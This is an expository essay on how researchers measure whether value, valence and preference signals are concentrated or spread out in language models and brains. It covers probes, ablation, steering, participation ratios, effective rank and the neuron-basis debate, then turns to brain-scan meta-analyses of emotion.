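# What concentrated and spread-out value signals in brains and language models can and cannot tell us

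## What a value signal is, and what it means for one to be concentrated or spread out

A value signal is activity inside a brain or an artificial neural network that varies with how good or bad something is. Neuroscientists look for these signals with scanners and electrodes. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how artificial networks work internally, look for them in the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. A signal is concentrated when a few parts of the system carry it and spread out when many do. Researchers in both fields have used this difference as evidence about value structure, which is how a system organises its evaluations and what those evaluations control.

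Two papers from 2026 report results that seem opposed. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found that under 1% of the numbers in a language model's hidden state suffice to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) studied how mentions of pain and pleasure influence another model's choices, and found that several attention heads share this influence. These results alone don't show that the first model has a small value centre and the second has none. Whether either result bears on what a model values at all depends on what the researchers counted and what they meant by value.

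### The parts of a transformer

Both models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Each token starts as a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. The list passes through a stack of layers (42 in Gemma-2-9B, the model Bianco and Shiller used), and each layer adds something to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a series of additions to a running vector, called the residual stream. The contents of the residual stream at one layer and one token position are a hidden state, and each number in a hidden state is a coordinate.

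Within a layer, two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between token positions. A head computes a weight for the current position and for every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of what it reads there, and writes the result into the current position's stream. A layer has several heads working side by side. After them comes the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, which works on one position at a time: it multiplies the stream by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a non-linear function g, and multiplies by a second matrix. In symbols, a layer turns x into x′ like this:

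$$x_{mid} = x + \sum_h \mathrm{Attn}_h, \qquad x' = x_{mid} + g(x_{mid}W_{in})\,W_{out}$$

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model then turns those scores into probabilities.

Studies use the word "neuron" for different things. Ferrando and colleagues reserve it for the numbers that g outputs inside the MLP, while Xu and colleagues use it for a single coordinate of the hidden state. So a "value neuron" in Xu and colleagues' sense is not an MLP neuron, and neither is much like a brain cell. "Unit" is a neutral word for whatever a given study counts: a voxel (a small cube of tissue in a brain scan), a cell, a coordinate, an MLP neuron, an attention head or a whole layer.

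### Four operations

Most of the evidence begins with an activation difference. Researchers run the model on many examples of one condition, average the activity, do the same for a second condition, and subtract one average from the other. Bianco and Shiller, for example, subtracted the average for prompts that mention pain from the average for prompts that mention pleasure. The result has one entry per unit. In a model with nine units, a difference would be concentrated if it were 3 in one unit and 0 in the other eight, and spread out if it were 1 in all nine. Both differences have a Euclidean length of 3, so the two conditions are equally far apart in either case. An activation difference also defines a direction, which is a weighted combination of units that researchers treat as one variable. They can score any hidden state by how far along the direction it lies.

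A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the hidden state x by learned weights w and adds a constant, giving w·x + b. If the probe does well on examples it did not see in training, the information is available in the activations. However, a flexible probe can learn the task by itself, so some studies train the same probe on randomised data for comparison. The model also may not use the available information. Ferrando and colleagues stress that accurate probes reveal a correlation and give no evidence that the model relies on what the probe reads.

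Most of what a probe reads can have little effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, to break the probe into features. The study ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped it 6% of the time, compared with 1% for randomly chosen features.

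That last step was an ablation, the counterpart of a lesion in a brain. Researchers remove part of the model's activity and see what fails. They can set a component to zero, replace it with its average, or subtract only the part that lies along one direction. Activation patching instead replaces activity with activity from another run. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a model completes "Rome is in" with "Italy", but when researchers copy in the output of one MLP from a run on "Paris is in", the answer changes to "France". That MLP output therefore carried information that decided the answer.

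Both methods can mislead. Zeroing a component may put the network in a state it never reaches in ordinary use, so a collapse in performance reflects general damage. Later components also sometimes compensate for a missing one, making a component that normally contributes look unimportant.

Steering adds a direction instead of removing one. It changes the hidden state h to h + εv, where v is the direction and ε is the strength. Researchers have made a model write text of the opposite sentiment by subtracting multiples of a sentiment direction from the residual stream. Successful steering shows that the direction can change the output, but not how much the model depends on that direction without steering. Very strong steering, like zeroing, may also put the model in an unnatural state.

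### Four things that go by the name of value

In the work of Xu and colleagues, value means predicted success. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where the value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from there on. They set the reward r to 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, so the value of a half-written answer s is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid s\,]$$

or simply the chance that the model will get the answer right if it carries on. This is close to what people call confidence.

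Valence is the positive or negative quality of a state, event or description. Lindquist, Satpute and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect*, define it as both the experience of pleasant or unpleasant feelings and the representation of objects as positive or negative. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Affective and Semantic Valence Among Women* gives the example of a person who sees a photograph and either feels happy or merely knows that it is "a happy family photo". Psychologists call the feeling affective valence and the knowledge semantic valence, and they find the two hard to separate because they often occur together. When an experimenter swaps the word "pain" for "pleasure" in a prompt, only the valence of the content is certain to change.

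A preference signal tracks which option a system would pick. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, recorded which task each model chose to do, and fitted a score to each task that best explained the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the residual stream. They were looking for an evaluative representation, which registers how favourable a thing is to the model in its current context, rather than a descriptive property, such as ice cream being cold rather than good. By their criteria, the signal should predict choices on new tasks, it should change when the model's evaluation of the same task changes, and steering along it should change the choice.

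The second requirement is the most informative, because a probe might predict choices just by recognising the topic. Gilg and colleagues compared harmful tasks with benign ones on the same subjects. With Gemma-3-27B in its default role as a helpful assistant, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the probe scored them 1.15 points higher. A second probe, which used only a separate program's encoding of the text, scored the harmful tasks lower in both cases. This is decent evidence that the first probe had found more than a description of the text, although the text-only probe did reverse under some other prompts, so context affected its scores too.

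It also matters whose preference a probe reads, because a model can hold information about what people like without choosing accordingly. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained probes to tell which of two replies a person had liked better. A linear probe got about 61% of held-out pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. The first version of the paper had reported 84.5%.

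Finally, some value signals concern named human values, such as honesty, fairness or tradition. A signal for honesty would be activity that differs between text that expresses honesty and text that does not. A model can have a clear concept of honesty without being honest, just as a habitual liar can.

Evidence about one of these quantities does not carry over to the others, because each can change while the others stay the same. A model may be almost certain to solve an arithmetic problem about deaths in a famine, so predicted success is high even though the valence of the content is low. It may also be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but prefer any other task it is offered. Neuroscientists make similar distinctions. Lindquist and colleagues excluded studies of reward from their analysis because they considered the motivation behind reward distinct from pleasure.

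Signals for different kinds of value can still overlap. Gilg and colleagues found that their preference probe also separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma-3-27B and 1.27 in Qwen-3.5-122B, though they had trained it only on task choices. They also cite Lu, Song and Wang (2025), who found a single axis in a smaller Qwen model that controlled judgments of value, sentiment and truth. Researchers had to discover these overlaps by taking a direction found with one kind of value and testing it on another.

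### The rival value structures

The oldest proposal, which goes back to Wilhelm Wundt in the 1890s, is that good and bad are opposite ends of one bipolar scale. Lindquist and colleagues explain that, if this is true, activity in the same set of brain regions should rise steadily, or fall steadily, as things go from bad through neutral to good.

The bivalent view holds that good and bad have separate systems. Some units respond to good things and others to bad things, and you can't infer the state of one group from the activity of the other. The two systems may often move in opposite directions, but they are separate because both can be active at once, as when someone both wants and dreads something.

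Lindquist and colleagues contrast both views with an "affective workspace", general-purpose machinery that the brain uses for both good and bad. In this view, a unit may take part in a pleasant state on one occasion and an unpleasant one on the next, and only the pattern across the whole population has a positive or negative valence. They give the example of the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. One of its smell neurons directs the worm towards or away from the same odour, depending on which other chemicals are present in its nervous system.

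There may also be no common representation of good and bad, only many local evaluations that depend on context. *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence* (Mohanta and Tye, 2025) describes "labeled lines", in which each stimulus has its own channel to a response. Bitter quinine leads to avoidance and chocolate milk to approach, but the brain never sorts them into bad and good. This wiring is fast and lets an animal change its response to one stimulus without affecting its other responses.

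Mohanta and Tye give a minimum standard for saying that a single cell encodes valence. The cell must respond differently to good and bad stimuli, and sensory features must not explain the difference. Suppose a cell in a male animal distinguishes sugar from the smell of a predator. If it distinguishes sugar just as sharply from the smell of a female, which also attracts him, then it is separating taste from smell rather than good from bad.

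The remaining possibility is that a signal is present but has no effect on what the system does. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls a variable epiphenomenal if a probe can read it but it has no causal connection to the output. Because this possibility concerns control, it is compatible with any of the other arrangements. A system might, for example, have a perfect bipolar scale that no later stage uses. Gilg and colleagues may have found such a signal in Qwen-3.5-122B. Their probe predicted held-out preferences better in Qwen (a correlation of 0.94) than in Gemma-3-27B (0.87). Yet steering changed how often Gemma chose the favoured task from about 1% to about 99%, and produced no comparable change in Qwen. They suspect that Qwen's architecture, which sends each token through only some of its parts, may interfere with steering at a single layer, so the signal could still affect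 Qwen's choices in a way their method didn't detect.

Mohanta and Tye note that many brain circuits can drive approach or avoidance when experimenters stimulate them, even though their cells' activity does not encode valence.

### Two tempting inferences

It is natural to hope that counting units will help choose among these possibilities. If a handful of units carry nearly the whole signal, they look like a module dedicated to evaluation. The names researchers give their findings encourage this inference. Xu and colleagues call their coordinates "value neurons" and call another set, which tracks unexpected gains and losses in the chance of success, "dopamine neurons". They describe the two sets together as a "reward subsystem", by analogy with cells in the brain.

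The opposite inference is that if a signal is spread out, with no single unit carrying it, there is no unified value. When the influence of pain and pleasure on a choice is scattered over many attention heads, the model seems to have no place where it weighs good against bad, only many small reactions that happen to add up.

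## How spread is measured, and why the answer depends on units, noise and averaging

Both inferences start from a count of the units that carry a value signal. In practice, almost every unit differs slightly between two conditions, so counting every unit that differs would include nearly all of them. A useful measure has to give large differences much more weight than small ones.

The participation ratio (PR) is one such measure. It starts from the activation difference between good and bad examples, also called the difference of means, which has an entry d for each unit i, and estimates how many units carry it:

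$$d_i = \bar{x}_i^{\,good} - \bar{x}_i^{\,bad}, \qquad PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i d_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i d_i^4}$$

In the earlier nine-unit example, the concentrated difference has a PR of 81/81 = 1 and the spread-out one has a PR of 81/9 = 9. Small contributions have little effect on the PR. Changing the eight zeros in the concentrated difference to 0.1 raises its PR from 1 to only 1.02.

The participation ratio (PR) measures how widely the difference between good and bad examples is spread across units, but a probe may need far fewer units to classify them well. Suppose the two groups differ by half a standard deviation in each of 4,096 coordinates, with independent noise in each. The difference is spread evenly, so the PR is 4,096. Yet a probe using any 40 coordinates, under 1% of the total, can classify about 94% of examples correctly, because the weak signals add up while the noise partly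 cancels.

The measured spread also depends on which vector goes into the formula. Some researchers use the weights of a trained probe instead of the difference of means, and the two can point in different directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions between the two and found that the best direction for steering lay closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading did.

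### Changing the axes changes the count

Take a direction with equal weight on all 4,096 coordinates of a hidden state. Its PR is 4,096, the highest possible. Now rotate the axes so that one of them lies along this direction. In the new coordinates the difference has a single non-zero entry, and its PR is 1. Nothing in the network has changed. A rotation R turns the hidden state x into Rx, and if every matrix W that reads the hidden state becomes WRᵀ, each product comes out as before:

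$$(WR^{\top})(Rx) = Wx$$

Even a direction chosen at random has a fairly high PR. If its entries follow a bell curve, the average fourth power is three times the square of the average squared entry, so the PR is about a third of the number of coordinates, or roughly 1,365 here. Researchers should expect a PR near this value if the signal has no special relationship to the axes they used.

Real measurements also depend on the choice of units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". They ranked units by estimated influence, kept the top ones, and replaced the activity of each of the others with its average. Then they measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They needed about 100 times fewer units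 when they used MLP neurons than when they used coordinates of the MLP's output, even though that output is just the neurons' activity multiplied by a matrix.

Bianco and Shiller counted larger units, attention heads, which raises the same problem because a single computation may extend over several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer model into simple pieces, chosen so that as few as possible are needed for any one input. In the attention layers, they found pieces with specialised functions that spanned more than one head. So an influence shared among heads could come from many small mechanisms or from a single mechanism that spans several heads.

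Rescaling the coordinates, like rotating them, can change the measured spread. A few coordinates with very large activations can dominate a difference in raw units but contribute much less once each coordinate is divided by its standard deviation. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) traced these large activations to the training algorithm.

### Small samples make a concentrated signal look diffuse

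Suppose that exactly 10 of 4,096 coordinates differ between good and bad, each by 1, and that the activity of every coordinate varies from example to example with a standard deviation of 1. The true PR is 10. With N examples per condition, each measured difference contains a random error with variance s² = 2/N, and the measured ratio comes out at about

$$PR \approx \frac{(10 + 4096\,s^2)^2}{10(1 + 6s^2) + 3 \cdot 4096\,s^4}$$

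With 200 examples per condition, s² is 0.01 and the measured PR is about 220. With 20,000 examples, the PR is about 11. At 200 examples, the error in each coordinate is typically only 0.1, but across thousands of coordinates the errors add about 41 to the sum of squares, to which the real signal contributes only 10. They add little to the sum of fourth powers, so the numerator of the PR grows while the denominator barely changes. Two laboratories using the same method on the same network could therefore report spreads that differ twentyfold because one used more examples.

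Real activations have correlated noise, so the exact figures will vary, but the problem is easy to check for. Researchers can split the examples in half, compute the difference in each half, and multiply the two results coordinate by coordinate. Random errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so their products average to zero. In this example, with 200 examples per condition, the products sum to about 10, give or take 1.4, compared with 51 for the ordinary sum of squares. A similar method with four batches corrects the fourth powers.

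### Pooling overstates what contexts have in common

Researchers usually average over many kinds of examples to cancel out whatever is specific to one topic. Because this removes the topic-specific parts, the average gives a misleading picture of any single context.

Take eight contexts, such as food, money and friendship. In each one, the difference between good and bad is a vector of length 1. Let 20% of its squared length lie in a direction that all eight contexts share, and 80% in a private direction at right angles to the shared one and to the other contexts' private directions. When researchers average the eight vectors, the shared part keeps its squared length of 0.2. The private parts shrink to 0.8/8 = 0.1. The shared part therefore makes up 0.2/0.3, or 67%, of the squared length of the average, though it never accounted for more than 20% in any context. For a shared fraction f and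 K contexts, the general formula is

$$\text{shared fraction of the average} = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)/K}$$

With 100 contexts it reaches 96%. The same arithmetic is a worry when neuroscientists pool brain-scan studies.

Averaging can also erase a signal. If a unit's activity rises for good things in half of the contexts and falls for them by the same amount in the other half, its average difference between good and bad is zero, even though it distinguishes them in every context. The affective workspace view predicts units like this, so a pooled average would be a poor way to look for them.

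### Comparing contexts gives an answer that survives rotation

A better approach is to keep the contexts apart and compare their difference vectors. Researchers can scale each vector to length 1, take the dot product of every pair, and arrange the results in a square table. The eigenvalues λ of this table show how the vectors are distributed over independent directions. Their participation ratio is a measure of effective rank, roughly the number of different directions that the contexts use:

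$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) notes that physicists and neuroscientists use this ratio widely. For the eight contexts above, one eigenvalue is 2.4 and the other seven are 0.8, so r = 64/10.24 = 6.25. The pooled average looked mostly shared, but the effective rank correctly shows that the contexts have little in common. In other uses of the ratio, researchers often subtract the average vector first, but they shouldn't do so here because the average contains the shared part they are looking for.

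Rotating the axes leaves every dot product as it was, so it leaves r unchanged too. The number of units in each difference and the number of directions across contexts can vary independently:

| How good and bad differ across eight contexts | PR of each difference | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate, the same in every context | 1 | 1 |
| One coordinate, a different one in each context | 1 | 8 |
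| Equal weight on all 4,096 coordinates, the same direction in every context | 4,096 | 1 |
| Equal-sized weights on all 4,096 coordinates, eight directions at right angles | 4,096 | 8 |

If a system has one scale of good and bad, the differences in all contexts should lie along nearly the same direction. If it has many local evaluations, the differences should point in many directions. In either case, a direction may involve one unit or thousands, so effective rank helps distinguish one scale from many, while a count of units does not.

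To tell a bipolar scale from separate systems for good and bad, researchers need a neutral condition as well as good and bad ones. On a bipolar scale, good minus neutral and bad minus neutral point in opposite directions, so together they have a rank of 1, whereas with separate systems they lie along two different lines and have a rank of 2. Researchers would first have to match the conditions for intensity, because good and bad things both tend to be more intense than neutral ones. Otherwise, a signal for intensity would also produce a second direction.

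Effective rank has a sampling error of its own, and it runs in the opposite direction to the error in the PR of a single difference. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that with P stimuli, Q recorded units and a true dimensionality of γ, the usual estimate comes out at roughly

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{naive}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

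With 100 stimuli, 4,096 units and a true value of 100, the estimate is only about 49. Too few contexts can therefore make many local evaluations look like only a few. Noise raises the estimate, because it adds a different random vector to each context's difference, and random vectors in a large space are nearly perpendicular. Chun and colleagues correct for the small sample by leaving out terms that pair a stimulus or unit with itself, and for the noise by combining two measurements of the same items.

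### Testing a probe in a new context

Researchers can also train a probe in one context and test it in another to see whether the shared part is strong enough to sort individual examples. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

Signals that look clean in one dataset often fail this test. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studied probes for whether an answer is correct. Probes trained on one set of questions, TruthfulQA, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another, HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The probe directions from the two datasets were nearly at right angles, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. Anyone who had studied only one of the datasets could have reported a strong, simple signal for correctness.

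But a failed transfer doesn't prove there is no shared direction. The probe may have relied on a cue specific to its training context because that cue was stronger. In the eight-context example, the difference from one context has a cosine of 0.2 with the difference from any other. The average of seven differences has a cosine of 0.36 with the eighth, because the parts specific to each context partly cancel. Averaging gives a misleading description of single contexts, but it helps researchers find what the contexts share, as long as they test the result on a context they left out. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that training on three datasets together improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models, by 31 and 28 points on two test sets in Qwen2-7B. The older GPT-2 models gained at most about 5 points.

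Many signals will probably turn out to be partly shared. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on one grammatical phenomenon and tested them on others. The probes mostly transferred, but they were more accurate on the phenomenon they were trained on, by an average of 14% at the critical word and about 7% at the end of the sentence. The same pattern for valence would suggest a common scale plus components specific to particular cases, which a yes-or-no answer about "one scale" could not describe.

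Successful transfer is more informative when the contexts differ more. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject (geography, science or history), and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers in the other two. The study left transfer to other formats for future work, so the probe could depend on how the questions were set up.

A particular danger is that a probe may detect wording rather than the concept it is meant to find. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) looked for a direction that separates moral questions framed by rules from those framed by consequences. When the study held out one source of questions at a time, the probe scored at least 90% on three of the four. However, simple word-count classifiers scored 100% on the original questions. After the study rewrote the questions to remove template phrases, those classifiers fell to chance and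 the activation probe fell to 59%, while a keyword search using markers that survived the rewriting scored 75%. A probe for valence could likewise transfer well because "terrible" and "wonderful" appear in every context.

Measured spread also depends on which data a probe is trained on. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens a model had yet to write. Probes trained on natural language beat a simple baseline in 29 of 44 tests on other datasets, while probes trained on artificial tasks did so in 2 of 28. With only the second set of tests, the signal would have looked almost entirely local.

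All of these methods assume that a direction has the same meaning at every strength, which can be wrong. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector that produces four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. A low effective rank is therefore good evidence that contexts share a direction, but weaker evidence that the model's later layers respond to it the same way each time.

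### Whether some units are special

Counting units is more informative where the network's computation depends on the choice of axes. This is true inside the MLP, because the non-linear function g acts on each neuron separately. Suppose g replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if you first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which g doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the rotation changes the result, researchers say that MLP neurons form a privileged basis. The residual stream has no step that applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately.

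Even in a privileged basis, a neuron may respond to several unrelated properties of the input. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons, where a feature is a property of the input such as being in French or mentioning pain. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions exactly at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in it typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in absolute value. A network could therefore give each feature its own direction with only slight interference, provided that few features are active at once. Each feature would then involve many neurons and share them with other features. A valence signal would be spread out because of this sharing, however the network's values were structured.

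Several studies in 2026 challenged this picture for MLP neurons. Using a better way to rank units, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons almost fully account for subject-verb agreement. They also asked a chat version of the same model for the capital of the state containing a given city. For most questions, changing one neuron's activity could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

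In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things has often expanded from one job into related ones. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He acknowledges that the estimate depends on how many weak activations researchers include and on what they count as one job.

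In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in response to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, a pairing that seems incoherent if you look only at what activates the neuron. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. If valence works similarly, its signal could involve many neurons and still be easy to interpret.

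Whether these neurons are few depends on whether you measure their share or their number. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a Qwen model and increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. The largest Gemma 3 model was more concentrated than the smallest by share, needing 21.5% of its neurons for each token instead of 37.9%, but more spread out by number, needing about 286,000 neurons instead of about 14,000.

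Results about MLP neurons don't necessarily apply to the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. Oskin provides evidence that the stream's axes are largely arbitrary. He inserted fixed rotations into small transformers before training, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. He also chose a random set of axes in advance and trained a model to organise its middle layers around them, with no loss of performance.

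But the axes are not completely arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters. One of their tests used people's ratings of 13,372 words for valence, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control). For each rating, they found the single residual-stream coordinate that tracked it best and measured the correlation on held-out words. Then they rotated the axes at random and repeated the search. The original axes did better in 9 of the 12 models, by an average correlation of 0.032. A rotation chosen to fit the ratings did much better than the original axes in all 12 models.

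The training algorithm may explain this slight preference. Most language models are trained with Adam or a similar algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) trained a simple matrix model from the same starting point in original and rotated coordinates. Ordinary gradient descent reached the same solution both times, while Adam's solution changed by about a third of its size. This fits de Varda and colleagues' finding that the preference is close to zero in untrained models and grows during training.

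de Varda and colleagues also trained linear probes for each property and found that the weights were concentrated on fewer units in the original coordinates than after random rotation, in every model. So a count of residual-stream coordinates, like the one behind Xu and colleagues' "value neurons", can pick up something real about a network. To find out how much, researchers would have to rotate the hidden states at random, repeat the count, and compare the two results.

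## Brain-scan meta-analyses of emotion and valence

Neuroscientists who scan brains have less choice of unit than interpretability researchers, who can rotate a hidden state and count its units again. Brain scans are divided into voxels, which are typically a few millimetres wide and contain many thousands of cells. The scanner measures blood flow or oxygen in each voxel, an indirect sign of how active the cells are. Neuroscientists have still used scans to argue over whether the brain has dedicated machinery for each emotion, and for good and bad in general.

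### Locationists and constructionists

William James wrote in 1890 that emotions either have "separate and special centres" in the brain or arise in centres that already serve movement and the senses.

Locationists hold that an emotion category such as fear corresponds to a particular brain region or circuit. According to *The brain basis of emotion* (Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, 2012), this view requires the region to become more active in every instance of the emotion (consistency) and for no other emotion (specificity). The best-known proposals assign fear to the amygdala, disgust to the insula, anger to the orbitofrontal cortex and sadness to the anterior cingulate cortex. Much of the support came from studies of animals and of people with brain damage. For example, rats retreat when experimenters electrically stimulate the amygdala, and one person with damage to both amygdalae reported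 no fear around snakes and spiders.

Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals, attributed emotions to circuits instead of single brain regions. He regarded emotions as behavioural adaptations that humans share with other mammals, each with its own inherited network. He named seven of these networks: SEEKING, FEAR, RAGE, LUST, CARE, PANIC and PLAY. PANIC, for instance, makes a young animal cry out when it loses its mother.

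Lisa Feldman Barrett, a co-author of the 2012 paper, holds that the brain has no circuit specific to fear. In her constructionist account, the conceptual act model, the brain builds each episode of fear from ingredients that it also uses for other mental states. One ingredient is core affect, the brain's representation of changes in the body, which people sometimes feel as pleasure or displeasure with some degree of arousal. Another is conceptualisation, the brain's use of past experience to make sense of those changes. The same bodily state can become a physical symptom, a feeling of being wound up or an instance of fear, depending on the situation. Emotion words group varied instances of an emotion into one category, and attention helps select among competing interpretations.

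Constructionists therefore expect the same regions to take part in many emotions and in non-emotional states. They also accept that a region can sometimes be more active in fear than in anger. Lindquist, Wager and colleagues call such a region "functionally selective" and use "specific" only for a region that responds to a single emotion.

Knowing whether emotion categories have their own brain circuits wouldn't show how the brain represents valence. A brain could use all the same circuits for fear and anger and still have separate systems for good and bad, or it could have a dedicated fear circuit and no common scale of good and bad.

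### How a coordinate-based meta-analysis works

Most scanning studies are small, false positives are common, and methods vary between laboratories, so researchers pool many studies. They rarely have the original scans and instead work from the coordinates each study published.

Each study starts with a contrast, such as activity while people look at frightened faces minus activity while they look at neutral ones. The researchers average over participants, test every voxel, and publish the coordinates of the peaks, which are the highest points of the clusters that pass a significance threshold. These coordinates leave out activity below the threshold, the pattern of activity inside each cluster, and the differences between participants. Decreases in activity are usually left out too. Lindquist and colleagues excluded them from their 2016 meta-analysis of valence because few studies report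 them, and because a decrease may only reflect what people were doing in the control condition.

The meta-analyst then draws a shape, called a kernel, around each peak. Lindquist's group uses a sphere. Voxels inside a sphere count as active for that contrast and all others count as inactive, however strong the original effect was. This blurs fine detail. The 2012 analysis used a radius of 10 mm, which gives each sphere a volume of about 4.2 cubic centimetres, more than twice that of a human amygdala.

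Next comes the density map. For each voxel v, the analyst computes the weighted proportion of contrasts that reported a peak nearby:

$$P(v) = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, I_c(v)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Here I is 1 if contrast c has a peak close to v and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w grows with the square root of the number of participants. A study that reports five peaks in one spot counts only once there. Satpute, Kang and colleagues (2015), in *Involvement of Sensory Regions in Affective Experience*, explain that when a method counts individual peaks, one study that reports many peaks in a region can make it look as if many studies found activity there. The map no longer shows which regions were active together in the same study, and pooling makes contexts look more alike than they are.

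To decide which densities are high, a computer places the same number of clusters at random across the brain, typically 5,000 times. Voxels whose densities are high relative to this null distribution, after correction for the number of voxels tested, appear in the final map. A region can appear there even if most contrasts have no peak near it. In the 2016 study, the left amygdala was among the most reliable regions, but only 22% of contrasts between positive and neutral conditions, and 26% of those between negative and neutral, had a peak near its main coordinate. Appearing in the map also doesn't show that a region is active only during emotion, so nobody can safely infer an emotion from activity there.

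### Opposed readings of similar studies

Vytal and Hamann (2010), in *Neuroimaging Support for Discrete Neural Correlates of Basic Emotions*, pooled 83 studies of fear, anger, disgust, sadness and happiness. Their method, activation likelihood estimation, puts a bell-shaped kernel around each peak instead of a sphere. They first mapped where the peaks for each emotion gathered:

| Emotion | Location of largest cluster | Size (mm³) |
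|---|---|---|
| Disgust | Right insula and inferior frontal gyrus | 14,208 |
| Fear | Left amygdala | 5,616 |
| Happiness | Right superior temporal gyrus | 4,880 |
| Sadness | Left medial frontal gyrus | 3,120 |
| Anger | Left inferior frontal gyrus | 2,408 |

Vytal and Hamann then subtracted one emotion's map from another's for all ten pairs. In every pair, each emotion had places where its peaks were significantly denser than the other's. Some of these differences could come from the experimental methods, since studies of fear often showed faces while studies of sadness often used films, music or memories to change people's mood. But when they analyzed only the studies that used faces, many of the clusters remained, including those for fear in both amygdalae.

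Vytal and Hamann also reanalysed the 106 studies that Murphy, Nimmo-Smith and Lawrence had pooled in *Functional neuroanatomy of emotions* (2003). The earlier analysis divided the brain into only eight sectors and could not distinguish happiness from sadness. Vytal and Hamann's method separated all ten pairs of emotions. So the earlier negative result depended on the size of the brain regions and the statistics used with them.

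Two years later, Lindquist, Wager and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They separated studies in which people felt an emotion from studies in which people perceived it in someone else. According to *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience*, they compared each emotion with the average of the other four. They tested whether peaks for an emotion were unusually dense in a region relative to the rest of the brain, and compared the raw proportions of contrasts that reported activity there. They also used regressions to estimate which emotions and experimental methods predicted activity in each region.

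The amygdala passed both the density test and the test of raw proportions for feeling disgust, only the density test for perceiving fear, and neither test for feeling fear. The right insula showed some preference for perceiving disgust, but only four voxels passed both tests. Activity in the left insula was most likely when people felt anger. The anterior cingulate showed no preference for sadness. The regressions linked the left orbitofrontal cortex to feeling angry, but the density test did not. Every region that was active for one emotion was also active for at least one other.

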